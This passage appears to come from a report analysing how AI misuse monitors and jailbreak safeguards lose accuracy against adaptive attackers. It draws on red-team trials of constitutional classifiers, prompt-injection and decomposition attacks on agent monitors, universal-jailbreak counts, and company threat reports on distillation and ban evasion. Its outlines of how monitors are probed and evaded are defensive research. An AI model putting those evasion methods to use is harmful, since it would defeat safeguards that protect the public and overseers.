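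A cleaner experiment would use two equally accurate detectors trained on different features. The company would act on the verdicts of one and silently record those of the other. Ordinary drift should reduce the accuracy of both. If the active detector lost accuracy faster, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much users had adapted to it, though some adaptation would probably affect the silent detector too.

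### The attack cycle at Facebook

Platforms such as Facebook face adversaries who react to the detector actually in use. By March 2011, Facebook was running 25 billion automated checks a day on what its users read and wrote. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, divide the contest with spammers and fraudsters into four repeating phases:

- **Attack:** the attack is under way and Facebook has not noticed it.
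- **Detect:** Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response, for example by training a classifier.
- **Defense:** the response is working and the attacker has not yet noticed.
- **Mutate:** the attacker has noticed and is looking for another method.

Attackers profit during Attack and Detect, so Facebook tried to shorten those phases and lengthen the other two, Defense and Mutate. If Attack and Detect together last 12 hours and Defense and Mutate together last 84, the attacker is in control for 12 of every 96 hours, or 12.5% of the time. Either halving the first period or doubling the second reduces this to 6.7%.

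In practice, acting quickly at the start probably mattered more, because attacks on a social network grow as they spread. In one case, criminals sent messages that tricked people into revealing their passwords, then used the stolen accounts to send more. The attack was growing exponentially within a couple of hours. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and responded immediately, and the volume then fell.

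Stein and colleagues thought that detecting and responding to an attack quickly could matter more than accuracy. They would rather accept a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait a day for a 1% rate while it spreads to 100,000. The attack would also have changed by then, making the training data less relevant.

Facebook tried to lengthen the Mutate phase by favouring features that were hard for attackers to change, even if features that were easier to change predicted slightly better. It tried to lengthen the Defense phase by disguising some of its responses so that attackers would take longer to notice them. A single timeline cannot show how much time either method gained, and Stein and colleagues warn that both phases can be short.

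Facebook also checked whether its classifiers were still accurate by withholding its response from a small group of flagged users and watching what happened, for example whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labeled unwanted. Repeating this every month would show whether precision was falling, but not how many attackers the classifier missed. AI companies could use the method for spam, but letting through a flagged request for help with a biological weapon would be too dangerous.

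### The price of a fake account

Black-market prices can be used to measure evasion without relying on what the defender catches. Criminals buy fake accounts in bulk, and the price partly reflects how hard an account is to create. Google made accounts harder to create by asking some new users to verify a phone number. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues report in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others.

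In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), the same researchers followed this market for ten months. They bought 4,695 verified Google accounts from sellers and, with Google's help, examined a random sample of 300,000 more. Market prices fell by 30–40% as criminals found cheaper ways to pass the phone check. The drop lasted until Google began to penalise verifications from carriers that criminals often abused.

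The price drop suggests that the phone check had decayed, which Google's own count of blocked accounts might not have revealed. The check was still useful, because even if 40% came off the smallest price difference, a verified account would have cost six times as much as an ordinary one. This added expense resembles the "drag" that RAND saw in armed groups, which had to keep spending resources to get around a defence.

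Account prices are an imperfect measure of detector accuracy. They also fall when demand drops or more sellers arrive, and Thomas and colleagues report only a correlation. Nor can researchers convert a price into a true-positive rate. But prices reflect every account on sale, including those the company has never detected, and an outside researcher can record them each week without the company's data.

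## Controlled tests of AI misuse monitors against adaptive attackers

Controlled tests can show how much of a detector's loss of accuracy came from evasion, because researchers keep the detector fixed and decide what the attacker knows about it. Records of malware and fraud rarely show this.

### Scores against fixed attacks

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into several requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, and the agent obeys it.

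The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models instructed to rate how suspicious each step was. They scored each monitor by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. They also checked whether the monitor's first flag fell inside a "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. The table shows four monitors that ran on the same language model.

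| What the monitor judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | First flag in harm window, decomposition | First flag in harm window, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
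| Extracts that a first pass picks out of the conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

The monitor that judged intent did best on decomposition but barely beat chance on injection. Every injection transcript contained a planted instruction, which the agent ignored in the harmless ones. The intent monitor reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it, and gave 63% of the harmless transcripts its highest score. A company that had tested only on decomposition might well have chosen this monitor. A change in the mix of attacks could then have sharply reduced its accuracy, even if no attacker was trying to evade it.

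Even the best monitors timed their flags poorly on decomposition. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and at most 3% of harmful transcripts got their first flag too late. Of 21 early flags the researchers inspected, 18 were on preparation for the harmful act, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no justification. An early flag on real preparation can still prevent harm, so the best monitor's 50% score makes it look worse than it would be in practice. However, the researchers chose each threshold using the same transcripts they scored, and the best result fell to 38% when thresholds were fixed in advance.

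The 10% ceiling on false positives is a larger problem. With a 2% ceiling, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold. Monitors like these could help rank cases for review, but they would block far too many harmless users if a company let them block users without human review.

Many monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused to do anything harmful. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of conversations on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed, but an investigator looking for malicious accounts might disagree, since the user had been working towards a harmful goal.

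### The same detector against static and adaptive attacks

Pramod and colleagues also ran a small study with an adaptive attacker. They took 40 harmful transcripts of each kind that a monitor had caught, and gave a language model up to five attempts to edit each one so that the monitor would miss it. After each failed attempt, the attacking model received the monitor's stated reason for flagging the transcript. An attempt counted as a success only if the edited transcript still contained the harmful act.

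The attacker succeeded against the monitor that judged intent on 5 of 40 injection transcripts and 2 of 40 decomposition transcripts. It succeeded against the monitor that judged actions in context, set to a 10% false-positive rate, on none of the injection transcripts and one of the decomposition transcripts. Attempts after the second produced no additional successes.

These results are encouraging, but the attacker was very constrained. The transcripts were frozen, so the attacker could not change what the agent did, which is what the better monitor judged. The attacking model had also written the transcripts. Zero successes in only 40 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers contrast their results with SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 test in which the AI agent was the adversary and chose its own actions. In that test, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate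 missed 20 of the 40 attacks on all ten tries. A person misusing an agent probably has more freedom than the attacker in the frozen transcripts and less than the agent in SLEIGHT-Bench, but neither experiment shows where between the two results that person's success rate would fall.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) give a more direct comparison in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. They tested the same prompt-injection defences twice, first against a fixed attack and then against software that tailors its attacks to each defended agent based on the agent's responses. CAD is the researchers' own detector.

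| Defence | Static attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks completed when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |
| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 16.0% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% | 60.5% |

PIGuard and CAD both scored perfectly against the fixed attack, so a buyer who saw only those results would not have expected one to protect better than the other. Against the adaptive attack, PIGuard let through more than three times as many attempts as CAD, and it also made the agent considerably worse at its ordinary work.

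The adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the static attack against the undefended agent and against PromptLocate. Subtracting one column from the other therefore understates how much protection some detectors lost. It is fairer to compare each detector with the undefended agent under the same type of attack. By that measure, PIGuard and CAD both stopped all of the static attacks, but PIGuard stopped about half of the adaptive ones and CAD about 85%. A real attacker could use whichever method worked better, so the higher success rate in each row is the safer guide to risk.

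When the researchers added simulated evasions to CAD's training data, they could reduce the success of adaptive attacks on this set of tasks to zero, with a modest loss of completed tasks. The simulated evasions were far cruder than the attacks in the test. This result supports the idea, which Dalvi and colleagues first tried on spam, of training a detector against the evasions it is likely to provoke. On a harder set of tasks, attacks became rarer only as the agent completed less of its work.

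Some monitors do badly even before attackers adapt. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used open monitors and a probe at a 1% false-positive rate. Attackers who ignored the monitor evaded it in 33–90% of harmful responses, depending on the monitor and the attack. Attackers who had practised on a copy of the monitor evaded all three at least 79% of the time. These ranges overlap, so adaptation doesn't explain all of the failures. The attackers practised entirely on their own computers, so a company watching its traffic would have had no warning. Adding a secret key to the monitoring method cut evasion by more than half.

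Liu and colleagues report that other studies, including 2025 work by Nasr, Carlini and others, show that many published defences fail once attackers adapt to them.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has tested several versions of its constitutional classifiers in large trials with human attackers. It trains these monitors on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The attackers try to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. A universal jailbreak matters more than an answer to one forbidden question because someone trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps.

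For the original test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), but nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, but none contained such answers to all ten.

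The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of all traffic, too much for a real product. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute than the model alone. It stopped more than 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the thousands of hours of human attacks had been tried on the prototype, not on this version.

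Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports a test that was open to the public. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the timing may partly reflect when people began to try hard.

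Participants in the public challenge had two advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test instructions for a weapon in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but says that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. In the earlier test, participants mostly received feedback on one submission and could then retry once. The faster feedback may help explain why the public challenge produced a universal jailbreak, as RAND's histories of armed groups would suggest, but the two tests also used different classifiers and questions.

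*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of the older design and three successors. The paper counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Live traffic refused | Added computing cost, older design = 100 |
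|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were no more robust than the older design, attackers making 198,000 queries would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The same calculation for the two-stage version gives about a 48% chance, so there is no real evidence that the final version is more robust than that version.

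The time to the first discovery has a similar weakness. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the person who found its only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system's quickest discovery took that long. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The average discovery on the two-stage version took 33 hours, slightly longer than the single discovery on the final version.

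None of the participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage or final versions. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who does the testing, even when the monitor stays the same.

Evading a monitor can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of evasion to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a graduate-level science test. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets an answer may therefore get a wrong one, which is another form of the "drag" that armed groups faced. The researchers warn that attackers can probably find methods that lower the model's accuracy less.

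### Expert time on successive models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a red team that attacks AI systems to test them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took an expert more than seven hours to develop. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

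The most recent figure, from May 2026, is in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reports that the red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The earlier seven-hour result concerned a different kind of misuse, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the red team's leader describes one model that took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

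Models seem to resist attack better when companies put more effort into protecting them. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards, including monitors, and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. Most of that effort has gone into a few severe dangers.

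Differences between companies are just as large. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2026) tested four models in July 2026 with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts assembled. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost to find one by random search |
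|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that their safeguards resist common, cheap attacks, but Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model under attack. An attacker might not need those methods. Someone blocked by Anthropic or OpenAI could find a way past a competitor's safeguards for less than $300, so switching providers looks easier than evading Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards.

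A newer model is not always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they found a similar or larger number in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

### Patches and withdrawal

A company that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its monitor, sometimes from very few examples. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues used a language model to generate many variations of each known jailbreak, then trained a monitor on them. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, their best method cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15.

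The defender already had an example when the experiment began, so the experiment measured how well a monitor recovers but not how long a company takes to notice the problem. Noticing may take longer than recovering, because a successful evasion produces no alert and the attacker has little reason to report it.

The most drastic response to a bypass is to withdraw the model. Aremu and colleagues mention that the government directed the suspension of Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, following a report of a potential bypass. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June 2026, and the model returned on 1 July. Withdrawing a model stops everyone who has the bypass from using it, but it also cuts off every legitimate user,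 in this case for 19 days.

A possible bypass in three days is compatible with a monitor that is hard to defeat, even though Anthropic's tests involved thousands of hours, because a popular model attracts many attackers at once. If 154 people each spent eight hours a day on it, they would match the 3,700 hours of the public challenge in three days. The episode is also weak evidence of how much misuse the monitor missed, since a report of one possible bypass does not show how many people could use it.

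### What hours to bypass measure

"Hours to bypass" can mean the time spent by the person who succeeded or the total time spent by everyone who tried, and the two can differ enormously. In further tests of Anthropic's older classifiers, people who found universal jailbreaks reported needing 27 hours on average, but that average excludes the time spent by people who found none. The institute's figure of seven hours is a specialist's working time, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

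Neither number measures calendar time. Suppose a monitor takes 3,700 hours of combined effort to defeat. Ten attackers who each work ten hours a week would need 37 weeks, while 1,000 such attackers would need less than three days. A better search tool would also shorten the time, even if the monitor stayed the same.

The institute's results compare different products, each tested at roughly one point in time, so they also don't show whether a single monitor becomes less accurate as it gets older. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours reflects what companies added between products. Measuring decay would require testing an unchanged monitor every month to see what share of real misuse it still caught.

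That share depends on how widely a bypass spreads and how quickly the company blocks it. Suppose a monitor normally catches 90% of malicious users, an expert finds a bypass in seven hours, and the bypass works every time for anyone who has it.

| Who has the bypass | When the company patches it | Malicious users caught, average over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of malicious users | Never | 89% |
| Half of malicious users | After two days | 87% |
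| Half of malicious users | Never | 45% |

The bypass took seven hours to find in every row. If nobody shares it, it does almost no damage to the average, even if the company never discovers it, although one user in that 1% could still do great harm. A widely shared bypass also does little damage to the average if the company patches it within days, the patch holds, and attackers do not immediately find another.

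## What AI companies have seen after blocking misuse

Real users may carry on after a company blocks them, unlike attackers in a controlled test, who stop when the test ends. The company sometimes sees what the blocked users do next, and several companies describe such cases in threat reports on misuse that their investigators found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), one of the most detailed, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

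These reports cannot show how common each response to blocking is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, while its September report describes a few dozen operations, chosen because they were notable and novel. Threat reports, like histories of armed groups, tend to leave out people who gave up, so adversaries look more persistent than they are. The reports also make the company look more successful than it is, because they omit anyone who returned undetected.

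### Moving to a model with weaker safeguards

Many of the cases involve distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objects when other companies do it covertly and on a large scale to copy Claude's abilities, usually through fraudulent accounts. The September report accuses seven Chinese companies of this.

According to Anthropic, researchers at Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, wrote a set of hacking exercises before releasing their GLM 5.3 model and tried to use Claude Fable's hacking skills to train it. Fable's safeguards made these attempts less effective, and Zhipu eventually gave up on using Fable. Its employees switched to another US company's leading model to solve the exercises, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic reports that they chose these models specifically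 because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

This is the same kind of substitution seen when armed groups turned from hardened targets to soft ones. Unlike the hijacking studies, Anthropic's account also describes how the adversary compared the safeguards. However, Anthropic does not publish its evidence for that comparison, and the account makes its newest model look good. Independent tests in July 2026 make the account plausible because they found large differences between companies' safeguards, but Anthropic does not name the other company.

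The safeguards' effect depends on how useful Zhipu's second choice was. If the competitor's model solved the exercises almost as well as Fable would have, Zhipu lost very little. Anthropic's data on Fable would look equally good whether Zhipu lost a little or a lot.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in a way that could have made it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had already built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developers changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Their test of the new version was set to fail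 if a request Claude would normally refuse reached Claude.

The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original request, so it had not lost accuracy on requests of that kind. But once the platform sent those requests elsewhere, Anthropic would have seen fewer of them, just as it would have if the scientists had stopped. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, so the classifier did not stop all help with the project.

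Users who switch models after being blocked can still end up with less useful help. Another researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers limited this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class of models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them, but Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. If Anthropic is right, the number of messages exaggerates how much the researcher gained.

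These cases fit the earlier prediction that people who misuse AI will change providers more readily than aims. Zhipu still wanted hacking skills and the virologists still wanted help with viruses. But investigators often recognise returning users by their behaviour, so they would be more likely to miss someone who came back with a different aim.

### Returning through new accounts

The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured came from operators it links to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

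Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to the second. Anthropic does not say how long this took or how much traffic Alibaba lost. Because the second pool already existed, the time Alibaba took to switch may be a poor guide to how long it takes to build a new one.

Bans can limit a campaign even if its operators replace every account. If they open *r* accounts a day and each lasts an average of *L* days before it is banned, they will have about *r × L* working accounts at a time. The table shows how many they would have to open each day to keep 3,500 working.

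| Average life of an account | New accounts needed each day |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 117 |
| 7 days | 500 |
| 1 day | 3,500 |

Finding accounts in a day instead of a week would multiply an adversary's cost of replacing them by seven. This is similar to the "drag" that countermeasures placed on armed groups. It would hinder a distillation campaign, which needs millions of answers, much more than someone who needs only a few.

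Resellers make it easier to replace blocked accounts. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese AI developers, which suggests that all three companies used the same reseller networks. Anthropic's earlier disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against the whole group. It also asks some suspicious users to verify their identity.

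That disclosure, published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three appear again in the September report.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Activity reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July |
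| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran a service reselling US models through a shell company; no count given |

If Anthropic is right, neither enforcement nor public exposure stopped them. But the figures do not show how much their activity grew, because the February disclosure does not say how long each campaign lasted and Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns. Anthropic alleges that some of the later traffic also had another purpose, with DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' output.

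A company can sometimes get Claude's answers without an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Banning an account cannot recover answers that someone has already copied and sold.

Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to publicise these cases. It competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February disclosure it cites the campaigns to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. Lichtenberg (2026), a business editor at *Fortune*, linked the accusations to a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but outsiders cannot check most of this.

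In February, Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private-sector entities around the world to extract the abilities of its models. This gives some independent support to the claim that covert distillation is common, but not to the accusations against particular companies. It also suggests that the problem is wider than Anthropic's list of Chinese companies implies. Anthropic's admissions that banned users came back are easier to believe, because they make its enforcement look weaker.

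### Searching for requests that get through

A company that Anthropic does not name tried to obtain Claude's reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text is valuable for training a rival model. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the company then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

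A high rejection rate offers little protection against a search of this size. If the safeguards had stopped 99.9% of the attempts, about 12 would still have worked. For even a 50% chance of stopping all 12,000, the safeguards could fail no more than about once in 17,000 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Similar attempts would tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual chance of stopping them all would be higher.

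The share of requests that a monitor catches can also collapse once an adversary finds a way past it. In this example, the monitor catches 99.9% of requests during the trial and almost none during the campaign that follows, until someone repairs it. A report based on the trial would badly overstate the share that the monitor catches the next day.

A search can also be fast. At the Alibaba campaign's peak rate, 12,000 requests would take about six minutes, perhaps less time than a human reviewer would need to open the first alert. Anthropic does not say how long this company's search took or how soon the larger campaign began.

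However, this kind of search is visible to the defender, because it leaves thousands of rejected requests in the company's records. Attackers who practise on their own copy of a monitor leave no such trace. An automatic system that detected the pattern could restrict the accounts before the attacker had found enough successful requests to use.

Anthropic also tries to make successful requests less valuable to attackers. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen answers less useful for training. Some companies responded by finding ways to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic added another restriction with Fable 5.1. In the economic models, such defences lower the gain from an attack instead of raising its cost, so they can reduce misuse even when the monitor misses the attack.

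### Rebuilding malware automatically

The September report also describes a Russian-linked espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If a product had, the agents rebuilt and changed the malware until it was no longer detected.

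This automates two phases of the attack cycle Facebook described in 2011, in which the attacker notices a block and then finds a way around it. In the earlier example, the attacker was in control for 12 hours of every 96. Suppose the attacker took 60 of the other 84 hours to notice the block and 24 to find a new method.

| What the attacker automates | Hours to notice the block | Hours to find a new method | Share of time in control |
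|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 24 | 12.5% |
| Finding a new method | 60 | 1 | 16% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 86% |

In this example, most of the attacker's gain comes from noticing the block sooner. AI agents that could rebuild malware in an hour would help much less without an alert that a security product had detected it.

Anthropic concludes that such groups can, "at least in theory", get past traditional detection faster than defenders can update it. The qualification matters because Anthropic does not say how long each rebuild took, how many there were, or how long the new versions stayed undetected. The case concerns detection by other companies' security products, not Anthropic's own monitors. Claude did part of the rebuilding, so Anthropic could interrupt the cycle by cutting off the group's access, though the group might be able to continue with another model.

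### How quickly people responded

The reports contain few dates. The table gives the response times for the cases above, together with one from the February disclosure.

| What happened | Response | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released a new model | MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it | Within 24 hours |
| Anthropic banned the biology platform's accounts | The operator regained access | Within days |
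| Anthropic banned the biology platform's accounts | The operator was developing the platform under new identities | Within weeks |
| Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts | Alibaba moved to a second pool | "Quickly" |
| Fable's safeguards degraded Zhipu's attempts | Zhipu changed models | "Eventually" |
| Security products detected GTG-20006's malware | AI agents rebuilt it | None |

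MiniMax redirected its requests within 24 hours to pursue a better model, not in response to a recent block by Anthropic. The 24-hour figure therefore shows how fast an organisation with working accounts can redirect its requests, but not how long it would need to recover from a ban or defeat a new safeguard.

The biology platform gives the clearest interval between a ban and a return, but it is only one case, and investigators were already watching that operator. Regaining access also does not mean that a monitor has decayed, because a user may open a new account within days and the same classifier may still block the first harmful request. To measure decay, Anthropic would also have to report what share of the returning user's harmful requests the classifier caught.

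### Riskier accounts with similar techniques

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger set of cases, which makes it possible to look for gradual change. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat posed by the user, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

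| | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a medium or higher risk score | 33.5% | 56.1% |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 | 16 |

The most common techniques also stayed much the same, with a modest shift towards work inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts there rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of hacking tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people, including some with little skill, were using Claude in live operations, not only to prepare for them.

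Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to 1.28, so for better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times as good at finding higher-risk users, relative to low-risk ones. That is possible, because investigators look hardest for serious cases. Claude also became more capable during the year, which could have raised the scores even if users had asked for the same things.

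Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so their results may not apply to all the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. They treated each account as a separate actor, so anyone who returned after a ban could count more than once.

The stable mix of techniques is weak evidence that enforcement did not push many people into different kinds of hacking. It is weak because people who successfully changed their methods might have avoided a ban and so stayed out of the sample. The study does not track people across accounts, so it cannot show whether the rise in risk was a response to monitoring.

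Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has used their findings to make its classifiers and probes better at catching high-risk behaviour. A repeat of the study would therefore be harder to interpret, because the next group of banned accounts may look more dangerous even if the people misusing Claude have not changed.

### Movement between companies and to open-weight models

OpenAI and Google have also seen people return after being blocked. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described the return of a covert influence operation that probably came from Russia. The operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that some hacking groups were automating account creation, which helped protect their work from bans.

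Many of these users already work with several companies' models. WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, and that many of the networks in its October 2025 report used ChatGPT alongside models such as Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again noted that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. Google found that a group it links to China had combined access to Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

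A user who already has accounts with three AI companies can respond to a refusal from one by sending the same request to another almost immediately. To establish this substitution, investigators would need to see both the refusal at the first company and the later request at the second. Showing that someone used several models is not enough, because a person making propaganda videos, for example, may need one model for the script and another for the pictures.

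No company can see from its own records alone that someone blocked by one provider has moved to another, so companies have to share information. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement, which allowed Anthropic to find and remove a political influence operation in Kenya that was using Claude. However, Anthropic does not say whether the person began using Claude before or after OpenAI's enforcement, so this may not be a case of switching providers.

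Other attackers steal access from legitimate customers. Anthropic describes a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has also seen attackers stealing access to paid AI services. Blocking a stolen key may also interrupt the legitimate customer's work.

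Some barriers held, even against an attacker who moved quickly between targets. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. During that campaign, the criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every one failed.

Some users are adapting to audiences as well as to AI companies. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that malicious users were removing well-known signs of AI writing from their content. Readers and social media companies look for those signs, so their removal does not show that OpenAI's own monitors had become less accurate. It does raise the question of whether publishing the signs helps malicious users hide them.

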